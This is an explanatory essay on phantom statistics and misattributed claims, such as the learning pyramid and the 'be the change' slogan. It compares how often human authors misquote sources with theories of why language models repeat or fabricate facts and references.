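# Do language models repeat and amplify phantom statistics and misattributed claims?

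## What phantom statistics and misattributed claims are

Phantom statistics and misattributed claims are much older than computers. A phantom statistic, also called an "orphaned statistic" or "zombie statistic", is a figure widely repeated as fact although its claimed source does not exist, has never been found or does not contain it. A misattributed claim is a quotation, finding or figure credited to a person or work that did not state it.

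Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from web pages, books and articles in which phantom statistics and misattributed claims are common. The models may repeat them more or less often than people do, and they may or may not spread them further. Measuring either requires a clear definition of an error. Two cases with well-documented histories, a set of percentages about memory and a slogan widely misattributed to Gandhi, help to define it.

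### The learning pyramid

Teachers and trainers have long repeated the claim that people remember only 10% of what they read, compared with 20% of what they hear and 30% of what they see. The supposed figure rises to 50% for things people both see and hear, 70% for things they say themselves, and 90% for things they say while doing them. The numbers usually appear on a drawing of a triangle or cone, which is why the claim is called the "learning pyramid". D. G. Treichler, a training manager at Mobil Oil, published this version in a trade magazine in 1967. He said the numbers came from studies but didn't name them.

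For *Excavating the origins of the learning pyramid myths* (2018), the philosopher Kåre Letrud and the librarian Sigbjørn Hernes turned Treichler's phrases into a large set of search strings. They ran these through two digital libraries, Google Books and HathiTrust, looking for the origin in texts published up to the end of 1940. The oldest match is from 1852, when a magazine contributor who signed as "C.W., Jun." remarked that what we read often fades and what we hear finds no lasting place in memory, while what we see stays for life. The remark contained no numbers and concerned how long memories last, not how much people retain. The numbers came in 1906, when the Reverend Charles Roads, arguing for large Bible pictures in Sunday schools, wrote that people remember one tenth of what they hear, five tenths of what they see, seven tenths of what they say and nine tenths of what they do. Letrud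 and Hernes found 63 versions in print between 1906 and 1940. Later writers converted the tenths to percentages, which is why the figures are so round.

The saying cannot have originated in research, because it was in print more than thirty years before 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published what historians generally count as the first experimental work on retention. Later experiments could in principle have confirmed it, but a 1912 review of 29 studies was inconclusive on whether people retain more from seeing than from hearing. Letrud and Hernes concede that nobody can prove the absence of a supporting study, but they seem right to put the burden of proof on those who use the figures.

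The American educationist Edgar Dale published the cone in 1946 to sort teaching materials from concrete to abstract. It had no percentages, and Dale warned readers not to treat it as a ranking of ways to learn. By the early 1970s an unknown person had added the retention figures to it, and many writers have since cited Dale as the source of the figures.

### How the source goes missing

This could have happened without anyone lying, although some people may have lied. Later in the same article, Roads wrote that the figures might not hold for all adults, and that they were "probably" right for children. By 1917 an insurance magazine was applying similar fractions to "the average man" without that doubt. It cited a new authority, a "Carnegie Bureau of Scientific Research" whose existence Letrud and Hernes could not verify. Nobody has shown that the insurance writer had read Roads. Other writers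 of the period attached the names of two famous psychologists, Hugo Münsterberg and G. Stanley Hall, to such figures.

The claim spread further through secondary quotation, which means citing a work that itself only cites the original source. Holbert investigated the claim's origin in *Toward Eliminating An Unsupported Statement In Engineering Education Research And Literature* (2009), after a schoolteacher asked for an authoritative source. Among recent engineering-education papers that gave a reference, most cited a 1987 article by James Stice, some only through a 1988 article that cited Stice. The earliest printed occurrence Holbert could find was Treichler's magazine piece. Stice published a refutation of the percentages in 2009. Some authors had also added that people remember these amounts "after two weeks", which no study supports.

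People also copy citations without reading the source. The training-research firm Work-Learning Research repeatedly found a bar graph of the percentages with a citation to a real 1989 paper by the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues. The firm's *Bogus Research Uncovered* reports that the paper contains neither the graph nor the numbers, and that Chi replied to an inquiry, "I don't recognize this graph at all." Many people had used the same wrong citation, so at least some of them probably had not opened the paper. Of 76 newsletter subscribers who answered a survey, 31 were fairly or definitely sure that they had seen the graph or used it themselves. The respondents were not a random sample, so the figure shows only that the graph had circulated.

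Eventually, people treat the repetition of a claim as evidence for it. Letrud and Hernes counted 418 peer-reviewed articles published between 1990 and 2013 that propagated some version of the pyramid, and 15 that questioned or criticised it. Most of the 418 stated it as fact, without discussion or even a citation. When a claim is this familiar, failing to find its source seems like the searcher's fault. On the website *a place for stories*, a critic of the pyramid recalls telling a colleague that there was no research behind the numbers. The colleague was confident that somebody had done the research and that the critic "just needed to keep looking".

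### "Be the change"

The Gandhi case differs in that the words do have an author. *Gandhi-Attributed Quote* (O'Toole, 2017), a post to an American Dialect Society mailing list, gives the history that O'Toole and other quotation researchers put together. In a 1974 collection of readings for teachers and parents, Arleen Lorrance described a programme called the Love Project and advised readers to "be the change you want to see happen". Diane Kennedy Pike listed the phrase among the project's six principles in a 1976 book. In 1989, 41 years after Gandhi's death, Robert K. Cooper's book on health and fitness had "Mahatma Gandhi said" in front of a version close to the modern one. Even specialists differ on the exact wording of the 1974 page, which a dictionary of proverbs transcribes with "wish" where O'Toole has "want".

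Gandhi did express a similar idea. Denizet-Lewis, in *"Be the Change." On the Misattributed Origins of a Popular Slogan*, quotes a passage from 1913: "If we could change ourselves, the tendencies in the world would also change." So it is correct to report that Gandhi held roughly this view, but wrong to quote the slogan as his words. The resemblance probably helps the error survive. The novelist Brian Morton, in a newspaper piece quoted in Waging Nonviolence's *Spare the quotations* (2011), granted that the line sounds like Gandhi at first, but said that on reflection it sounds like a bumper sticker. When Denizet-Lewis mentioned a plan to visit the phrase's author, Lorrance, his father thought he meant Gandhi.

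Crediting Lorrance corrects the quotation, but the pyramid's figures have no right source to cite, so the only correct thing to do is to stop using them as fact.

### Four different failures

Complaints about bad sourcing tend to conflate four problems that need different checks. *Edgar Dale's Pyramid of Learning in medical education* (Masters, 2013) reviewed 43 journal articles and conference papers that used the pyramid, and all four problems appear there.

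Some authors gave the percentages without citing a source, so a reader must search for evidence from scratch. Asking the apparent source may not help either. The National Training Laboratories, an American institute to which many writers credit the pyramid, told Masters that the figures came from its own research, but it has never been able to locate that research.

Misattribution credits a claim to the wrong person. These retention rates are false, and writing that Edgar Dale found them adds a second false statement, which a reader can check only by knowing what Dale published. The Gandhi slogan's only error is its attribution, since advice needs no data.

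A quotation error occurs when a writer cites a real source that does not support the claim. Researchers call the error major if the source gives no support and minor if a detail is wrong. The graph with Chi's name on it is a major error, and checking only that the 1989 paper exists would not have caught it.

The remaining failure is the non-existent reference, which cites a work that nobody ever published. Such errors appeared well before chatbots. One nursing and radiography paper from 2007 cited "Dale TB" in volume 38, issue 9 of the *American Journal of Education* for 2000, pages 63 to 69. The journal's volume for 2000 was number 108. Volume 38 appeared in 1930, and its ninth issue began at page 641. Another reference listed "Merrill CE" as an author. Work-Learning Research had earlier noticed that a popular diagram of the pyramid displayed the name of a publishing house, Charles Merrill,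 in a way that could be mistaken for a person's name.

The line between a non-existent reference and an ordinary citation error, such as a wrong year or page, is not sharp. Masters found a citation to a 1990 paper by Lagowski called "Retention rates for student learning", in volume 67 of the *Journal of Chemical Education*, page 811. No such paper exists, but an editorial by Lagowski appears on that page under another title, and it quotes the percentages from Stice. A strict auditor will count this reference as non-existent and a lenient one will count it as a wrong title, so two audits of the same papers can report quite different rates.

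One sentence can also contain several errors. "Dale showed that people retain 10% of what they read" states a phantom statistic and credits it to the wrong person, and if it cites the invented 2000 article, its reference is fake too. Replacing that reference with Dale's actual book would fix the fake reference but create a quotation error.

### How a model comes by its claims

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The training software has the model assign a probability to every possible next word in a passage (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word). It then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the word that actually follows a little more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and it doesn't have to link a sentence to its source.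 If many pages follow "10% of what they read" with "20% of what they hear", the adjustments make that continuation more likely, whether or not anyone ever measured those percentages.

Debunkings repeat the same figures, and models train on debunkings too. Developers also train models further using people's ratings of answers. But according to Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *Truth Forest*, a model trained on extensive, noisy data is not inherently factual, and the software that scores answers during the later training may reward ones that nobody can verify.

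A model answering from memory can use only what training left in its parameters. If asked for a reference, it produces an author, title, journal and year the same way it produces any other text. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay (2025) compares this to asking a person to cite papers without looking anything up. Tay calls non-existent references "ghost references".

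With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and gives the results to the model, which writes an answer and can cite them. Tay argues that tools that search a closed scholarly database can rule out non-existent references almost entirely, though the answer may still misstate what a real document says. Searching the open web gives weaker protection because the errors are already there. In late 2025, Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about a ghost reference with 43 citations in Google Scholar. The answer wrongly confirmed that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that had itself cited the ghost reference. A paid version detected the fake only some of the time. Tay tested just one reference, and newer models have since come out, but the trial shows how retrieval can make a repeated error look confirmed.

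Models can therefore make two kinds of error. They can repeat a false or unsourced claim that was already in their training text or in a page they retrieved, or they can fabricate one that no earlier text contained. A chatbot that recites the pyramid is repeating what hundreds of academics wrote. If it invents an article by Dale to support the pyramid, that is fabrication, and the fair comparison is with the author who produced "Dale TB".

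### Error rate and amplification

Even if a model gets only a small share of its claims wrong, each of those errors may still spread widely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lecturers give the wrong source for one claim in ten and a model for one in fifty. If the lecturers cite sources for 10,000 claims a year and the model for 10 million, the lecturers make 1,000 errors and the model makes 200,000, even though its error rate is a fifth of theirs. These totals don't measure how far the errors spread, because most of a chatbot's answers go to one reader, who may do nothing with them, while a mistake in a textbook reaches a whole class every year.

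Once a false claim has appeared, its spread depends on how often it is copied. If each copy leads to an average of R further copies and R is below 1, a single error produces an average total of 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), copies, counting the original. The total is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the expected total in this simple model has no limit. R depends on who publishes the claim, who trusts it and whether anyone checks it, so it can't be calculated from an error rate alone.

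The learning pyramid shows how little a correction may do to slow a claim's spread. *Previous Attempts to Debunk the Mythical Retention Chart and Corrupted Dale's Cone* (Subramony, Molenda and colleagues, 2014) dates the first attempts at debunking to 1971 at the latest. Masters's review of literature from 1946 to 2012 found 43 medical-education papers that used the pyramid. A follow-up using the same method, *Edgar Dale's Pyramid of Learning in medical education: Further expansion of the myth* (2019), found 41 more from a period of less than six years, some of which cited refutations as support. Growth in academic publishing probably accounts for part of the rise, but there is no sign of a fall. *Acquiesced and unrefuted* (Letrud, 2020) reports something similar for the Hawthorne effect, the poorly supported claim that workers at an Illinois factory became more productive because researchers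 were watching them. Of 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the effect, 468 affirmed it and 40 rejected it.

All of that happened without chatbots, so amplification here means an increase in a claim's circulation or apparent authority beyond what it would have had without models. A trainer who gets the pyramid from a chatbot, but would otherwise have taken it from a colleague's slides, has not increased its circulation. A chatbot that replies that Dale never published any percentages may reduce it. To show amplification, a researcher needs to estimate what people would have written and believed anyway, and counting wrong answers does not provide that estimate. Tay thinks non-existent references could now spread faster, because models can produce them quickly and web searches can then find them, but wrote in 2025 that there was not yet good data on the size of any increase.

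## How often human authors misquote their sources

Comparing models with people requires a figure for how often people misquote their sources, and the best one comes from medicine. Since 1985, researchers have sampled references from medical journals and checked whether each cited work supports the sentence that cites it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 of these studies, covering 32,074 quotations. In these studies, a "quotation" is any claim with a cited source, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

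They estimated that 16.9% of quotations are wrong, or about one in six. Major errors occurred in 8.0% of quotations and minor errors in 7.8%, while 5.3% were secondary quotations. These rates add up to more than 16.9% because each is an average from a different set of studies, as few studies reported every kind of error.

The 1985 study by De Lacey and colleagues gave examples of major and minor errors. One major error was the claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, which was supported by citations to sources that did not mention the syndrome. A minor one was a reference to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In an earlier study of psychiatric papers, Baethge judged that only 5% of the wrong quotations were negligible for the message of the paper that contained them.

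Misquotation rates vary widely between studies. The 95% confidence interval, 14.1% to 20.0%, shows only the uncertainty in the average. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which one would expect the result of another similar study to fall, is 5% to 46%. A model that misquoted its sources 30% of the time would therefore do worse than the average medical author but no worse than some samples of medical authors. A fair comparison would need the same checkers to grade both.

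The rate of quotation errors has not improved in about forty years, even though looking up a cited paper required a trip to a library in 1985 and now usually takes a minute. Journals with higher impact factors had only slightly fewer errors. Baethge and Jergas list the usual advice, starting with reading a paper before citing it, but concede that it has not worked. That failure is one reason for the interest in software that detects quotation errors automatically. The newest quotations in their pool date from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots can hardly have affected the estimate.

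### What to divide by

Authors often cite the same reference at several points in a paper, so 100 references might account for 156 quotations. If a checker finds that 20 of those quotations are wrong, the error rate is 20% when divided by the number of references but 12.8% when divided by the number of quotations.

The ratio of 1.56 quotations per reference is the average from the 14 studies that reported it. Many others reported only the number of references, so Baethge and Jergas used the average ratio to estimate the number of quotations for 22 of the 46 studies. The error rate was 12.7% in those 22 studies and 21.5% in the other 24. This gap may be an artifact of the estimate, because multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 to undo the adjustment gives roughly 20%, close to the rate in the other studies. Perhaps some of the checkers had looked at only one quotation per reference, in which case the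 adjustment added quotations that nobody had checked and wrongly lowered the rate. Baethge and Jergas think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high, and they seem to be right.

The same problem explains why authors appear to have become more careful since 2015. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a total error rate of 25.4% from 28 studies, which is higher than the 2025 figure, but it mostly divided errors by references. When Jergas and Baethge recalculated the rate for the same 28 studies by the newer method, they got 17.0%. Leaving secondary quotations out of the 2015 analysis, where the studies allowed it, also lowered the rate, from 25.4% to 21.5%.

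Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, asked a narrower question and arrived at an error rate of 14.5%. He used only 15 studies that aimed to represent medicine or one of its specialties, and considered only original research articles. He divided the number of errors by the number of quotations, which he estimated for ten of the studies. Where he could, he counted secondary quotations separately, and he put their rate at 10.4%. One of his examples of a major error is a paper stating that the lead levels in its human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure. The study it cited was about rats, and had found that their kidney failure persisted after their lead levels returned to normal.

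The three reviews' estimates differ less for major errors. They were 11.9% in 2015 and 8.0% in 2025, and Mogull's figures imply about 9%, since nearly two thirds of the errors he counted were major. Checkers also seem to agree more readily about major errors than minor ones, though Jergas and Baethge knew of only one study that had measured agreement separately for each. In that study, agreement about minor errors was poor. The major-error rate is therefore probably the better human benchmark for a model, provided that testers also count quotations rather than references.

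### Beyond medical journals

Even an accurate misquotation rate for medicine would not measure how often authors repeat phantom statistics, because a quotation counts as correct if the source makes the claim, whether or not the claim is true. An author who cited James Stice's 1987 article for the learning pyramid would be counted as correct, or at worst marked for secondary quotation, because the article contains the percentages. None of the 46 studies counted claims that needed a citation and had none.

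The review also left out studies that followed the citations of a single paper. Researchers tend to choose a paper for such a study because they already know that people misquote it, and the results can be extreme. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* reports that 70% of citations of one laboratory's article on folic acid were inaccurate, compared with 12.3% of citations of 19 other articles from the same laboratory.

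The best evidence for other disciplines is a survey. In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) showed 2,648 researchers a paragraph from a published article that cited their work and asked whether the citation was appropriate, and 16.6% said it was not. The rate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering and technology, but differences of that size could easily be chance. In response to a separate question, 8.1% said their article was unrelated to the statement it was cited for or contradicted it.

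These figures are very close to the medical ones, and the people judging the citations knew the cited work better than any outside checker could. But only about 2% of the team's almost 128,000 invitations got a reply, partly because spam filters blocked many of the emails. Four fifths of those who replied worked in the health or life sciences. Authors are also fairly tolerant, since 43.7% of those who thought a citation oversimplified their article still called it appropriate.

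Smaller studies in other fields give similar or slightly lower rates. Wakeling and colleagues list a marine ecology study with a total error rate of 13.6%, more than half of it from secondary quotations. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes a check of 306 citations in ecology. The cited article gave no support in 7.2% of cases. In another 11.1% it was ambiguous, and could sometimes be read as making the opposite point. Classifying quotations only as right or wrong does not show these ambiguous cases.

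Most of what models learn from is not scholarship, and comparable misquotation rates for journalism and popular writing are hard to find, partly because newspaper articles and web pages seldom give references that anyone could check. Both of the reviews by Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of quotations on the web and in advertisements. The medical figure doesn't establish whether popular writers misquote sources more often than academics, who at least have reviewers.

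Researchers can count how often a single bad figure is repeated. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that had not been peer reviewed and gave no evidence for it. They found the estimate 37 times in popular media and in 76 academic articles, which had been cited 4,125 times in total. Some writers had changed the number or its context. These counts show how widely the estimate spread, but they don't give the rate at which authors misquote their sources.

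### Copied misprints

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how often authors cite papers they have not opened. They examined 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper and found that 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. They reasoned that an author who repeats an earlier misprint probably copied it from someone else's reference list.

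Of the 196 misprints, 45 were distinct, so at least 151 authors repeated an earlier misprint. Assuming the other 45 authors consulted the original, the share of all citers who did so is about 45/196, or 23%.

The 45 may have copied too, and made a new slip while doing so. To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a simple model in which each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper. With probability R the author goes to the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands, misprint included. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability M. If N is the total number of citations, the share with a misprint, T/N, eventually settles where

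T/N = M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N.

The first term on the right is new misprints and the second is old ones that somebody copied. The expected number of distinct misprints is N × M, so one can replace M with D/N and solve for R:

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D).

Their numbers give an R of 0.22, or 0.17 without the assumption that the share has already settled. From this they conclude that only about 20% of citers read the original.

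Simkin and Roychowdhury counted someone as having "read" a paper if they had consulted it or a trusted database when compiling the reference list. This definition is generous, but it is also harsh because a physicist who had studied the paper for years and then copied the reference from a colleague's article would count as a non-reader. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, they concede that nobody can rigorously prove that those who copy a reference have not read the paper. Anyone who quotes the result as "80% of scientists don't read what they cite" leaves out both the definition and the concession.

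The argument that identical misprints cannot be coincidences also contains a mistake. The paper puts the number of ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong at 10,000, but there are only 36, since each of the four digits has nine wrong alternatives. Two authors who each mistype one digit will therefore sometimes produce the same wrong number. Coincidence is still a poor explanation for the 78 identical misprints, because if all 36 errors were equally likely, each would appear only about five times among 196 misprints. The follow-up *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* similarly argues that for easy typing mistakes to explain the 78, a single mistake would have to account for about 40% of all misprints. It also considers errors in the citation database and authors who repeat their own earlier misprint, and acknowledges that the model would need changing to handle the repeats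 properly.

Later, *A mathematical theory of citing* gave the estimate as 0.2 ± 0.1. It offered indirect support from a preprint server, where differences in how often people read papers explained about 20% of the variation in citations. That percentage measures something different from the estimate, so the similarity between the two figures means little. The misprints show that copying references is common, but it remains unknown how many of the copiers had read the paper.

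### How citations turn a guess into a fact

A copied reference spreads a claim without adding evidence for it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) shows how far a claim can spread this way. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg then mapped the 675 citations these papers made when discussing that belief.

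Ten of the papers contained the main experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four received 94% of the citations to these data. Two of the six also came from that laboratory, so other authors were avoiding an unwelcome result or had never heard of it, rather than simply favouring one research group.

Researchers could easily have missed the critical evidence because of how citations were connected. Greenberg counted 220,553 supportive chains leading from one paper to another, and 95% of all chains passed through four reviews by one research group. The reviews contained no data on the question and directed readers to the supportive experiments. (Greenberg calls this "amplification", but he isn't referring to language models.) He then simulated what would happen if the papers that made a supportive claim also acknowledged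 the equivalent critical evidence. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked as authorities under an algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages.

Some claims became more certain as later papers cited them. One paper had proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations offered in support of this claim about timing, but nine were to papers that did not discuss timing. He also obtained nine research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained biased citations or hypotheses presented as facts.

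The study covers one belief, chosen by a specialist in the disease, and another reader might classify some of the sentences differently. A second researcher checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers. Greenberg ran no experiments, so the study can't show whether beta amyloid damages muscle, only whether the citations justified the confidence. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in a network of studies on removing secondary tumours from the lung, where authors who favoured the operation cited each other heavily and cited an article questioning its effectiveness only twice.

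In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two claims through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures provided original data, and 60% to 80% of the citation chains ended at a document that had no data or did not contain the number. At least six citations for the 40% figure were to a 2014 United Nations report that does not contain it.

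A poorly sourced number can still be accurate. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the shares from available data and models, irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, and most of the simulations were at or above 70%. The 40% figure had less support. For wheat and maize, the range was 18% to 50%, and four fifths of the simulations were below 40%. The 70% figure is therefore roughly defensible and the 40% figure is probably too high, but an author copying them from an introduction would have no way to tell.

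Misquotations of a source can all err in the same direction. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies* describes an analysis that found no significant link between an object's size and failure to remove it without surgery. Four later publications misquoted the analysis, each time reporting factors with no significant effect as predictors of failure. Three others quoted it correctly. A reader who saw only the four might mistake the repeated error for agreement among sources.

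Researchers who notice that their work has been misquoted usually do nothing about it. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 46.4% of the researchers said they had come across an inappropriate citation of their own work and not acted on it. Only 11.3% had ever taken action, such as writing to the authors or the journal.

### Academic urban legends

Corrections can also be wrong. Many people know that spinach contains less iron than its reputation suggests, and many have heard that the reputation arose because a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point, making the figure ten times too high. In "Academic Urban Legends" (2014), the Norwegian researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal looked for the source of that explanation. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog on academic publishing, he found the decimal-point story as full of errors as the belief it was supposed to correct.

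Passages from Rekdal's article, reproduced in skybrian's *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, show how this happened. A writer named Bender had suggested a possible decimal error, using the words "appears to have been". In 1981 Hamblin stated it as fact in the *British Medical Journal*, dating the mistake to the 1890s and its discovery to the 1930s, without giving a reference. A year later Bender also stated it as fact, with a date two decades earlier than Hamblin's. Rekdal could not tell whether Bender had found something new, had read Hamblin or had just grown more confident. He thought Hamblin had probably taken the story from Bender, but he had no direct proof. The criminologist Mike Sutton had argued in 2010 that contamination, or confusion between fresh and dried spinach, better explained the old figures.

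Rekdal's most important point is that when authors copy a claim or a reference without crediting where they found it, one person's mistake looks like several independent findings that confirm one another. After thirty years of such copying, some authors no longer thought the decimal point story needed a reference.

Letters to the editor can start the same process. Rekdal told Science Norway's *Junk science and urban legends in academic journals* about the well-known British botanist David Bellamy, who wrote in *New Scientist* in 2005 that 555 of the 625 glaciers under observation were growing. Bellamy had taken the claim from a political website, which gave a false figure of 55 percent and credited it to a *Science* article that did not exist. He had apparently meant to type "55%" but missed the shift key, which raised the figure to 555 glaciers, or 89%. Opponents of climate science then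 began quoting it on Bellamy's authority.

Spoken claims are even harder to trace. Many medical writers have quoted William H. Stewart, a former US Surgeon General, as saying that medicine had conquered infectious disease. According to *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, he never promoted that idea. People recalled a speech of his more than two decades later, nobody located a transcript, and then someone published the remark with an incorrect citation. As with Gandhi's slogan, its plausibility helped the quotation spread, since many prominent doctors at the time did believe it.

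Academics also repeat a false claim about their own work, that most academic articles are never cited. Harzing (2025), in *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices*, traced the claim to three articles that estimated the uncited share at about half to 90%. Recent studies find that uncited articles are much rarer, but authors have kept citing the three articles and have ignored or misrepresented the work that refuted them.

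### A reference that nobody wrote

The best-documented non-existent reference from before chatbots is to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* (2000). The publisher Elsevier made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, noticed it in a journal's instructions and couldn't find the article. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports that 398 works in the Web of Science, a citation database, had cited the made-up article by October 2017.

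Nearly 90% of them were conference papers, and most of those had appeared in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. Harzing found the explanation in a conference's submission template, a dummy article for authors to overwrite with their own text. Its reference list included Van der Geer, and some authors had evidently forgotten to delete the example.

This accounts for papers that listed the reference without using it, but others cited it as evidence. Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most-cited works that the database recorded as citing it, and eight of them cited it for a statement on an unrelated subject. Other papers cited it for statements about semiconductors, blood pressure and resistance to cancer drugs. She suspects that numbered references are partly to blame, because a "[1]" in the text does not show an author or editor which work it stands for. She also suspects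 that a fault in the publishing software may have contributed.

Fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 Procedia papers Elsevier had published since 2009 contained the reference, but that was enough to give an article nobody wrote more citations than most real ones ever receive. Two years later, Harzing found in *The phantom reference strikes again* that the citation count had passed 500, even though Elsevier had closed the two Procedia series responsible for most of the citations. By November 2020, Google Scholar, which covers more publications, showed 1,180, according to a blog hosted by Rutgers University (2020). Elsevier had meanwhile changed the year in its example from 2000 to 2010, and authors had begun citing that version too.

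## Why a model would repeat or invent a claim

Language models tend to fabricate claims about things their training text rarely mentions, and to repeat false claims that appear in it many times. Researchers have a much better theory of fabrication than of repetition. The main result in the theory of fabrication uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how often a newly trained model will invent facts.

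### Facts seen only once

The theory builds on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, following an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose someone has 1,000 documents, each stating one fact, and wants to know how likely the next document is to state a new one. If 200 of the documents state a fact found in no other, a document picked at random has a 20% chance of stating a fact that the other 999 don't. The next document should therefore have about a 20% chance of stating a new fact.

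Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied this to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements that it assigns a given probability appear, on average, that often in text like its training data. In the example, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen, because new facts turn up that often. It cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

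The exact bound is

H ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

H is the share of the model's statements that are false (Kalai and Vempala call these "hallucinations"), n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by n. C is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1. There are at least e^s false statements for every true one, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

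The last term is large when n is small. With n at 1,000 and δ at 5%, it is about 17 percentage points, so 200 facts seen once guarantee a fabrication rate of only 3%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 200,000 such facts in a million documents, the guaranteed rate is 19.5%. M is a share of documents, not of distinct facts. If the other 800 documents in the small example state 100 facts eight times each, two thirds of the 300 distinct facts appear only once, but M is still 20%.

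A model could avoid fabrication by only repeating facts from its training text. It would then give no probability to new facts, so its miscalibration would be about 20 percentage points and the lower bound on its fabrication rate would fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody can prove a much higher bound in general, because a program that repeats known facts 80% of the time and otherwise picks unseen statements at random is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its output is false.

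The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the training text contains no errors, that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The last assumption restricts the proof to arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It excludes arithmetic, which follows rules, so a model can get a sum right without having seen it.

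Training text can make some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to scientific guesses of this kind. If each guess has an even chance of being true, a model should make about one discovery for every falsehood. In the paper's experiments on materials and DNA sequences, training data with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct predictions. Page numbers and survey percentages mostly don't follow patterns that would support such guesses, so the original assumption that unseen facts are arbitrary is reasonable for the claims at issue here.

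Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on very simple models that generate each item in a film record from only the item before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the rate of false records to stay below the share of facts seen once.

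Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two older kinds of language model, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. In a small T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut fabrication by roughly 40%. Doing the same with GPT-2 models increased fabrication, though repetition at the start of training reduced it slightly. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts, and they warn that it may then bring those facts up too often. That warning may also apply to phantom statistics, which people have already repeated many times.

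### Judging and writing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to other kinds of error by comparing writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Half the statements to be judged are true ones from the training text, and half are false ones chosen at random. If E false statements are possible, one can use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E.

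Suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a fraction a of what the model writes. Suppose it also rejects a fraction b of the true text. If the model is calibrated, about a fraction b of its own output must then fall below the threshold too. True statements can fill very little of that output, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of it is false. In total, at least about a + b of the model's output is false. The judge's error rate on the even mix is (a + b)/2, which gives

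rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgment − small corrections.

A model will therefore write falsehoods wherever it cannot, for whatever reason, tell them from truths. The earlier result is a special case of this, and Kalai and colleagues extend it to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a newly trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

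"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says less about errors in the training text. Under "garbage in, garbage out", it notes that models replicate these errors, but it gives no formal treatment because it treats the point as self-evident. Its proof assumes error-free training text, and it suggests that real error rates would be higher. The theory therefore doesn't predict how often a model will repeat a phantom statistic.

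### Falsehoods seen many times

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 training texts about the learning pyramid present it as fact and 30 debunk it. A model that only imitates text would present it as fact in about 70% of its answers to a neutral question. If the software always chose the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random, the model would do so every time.

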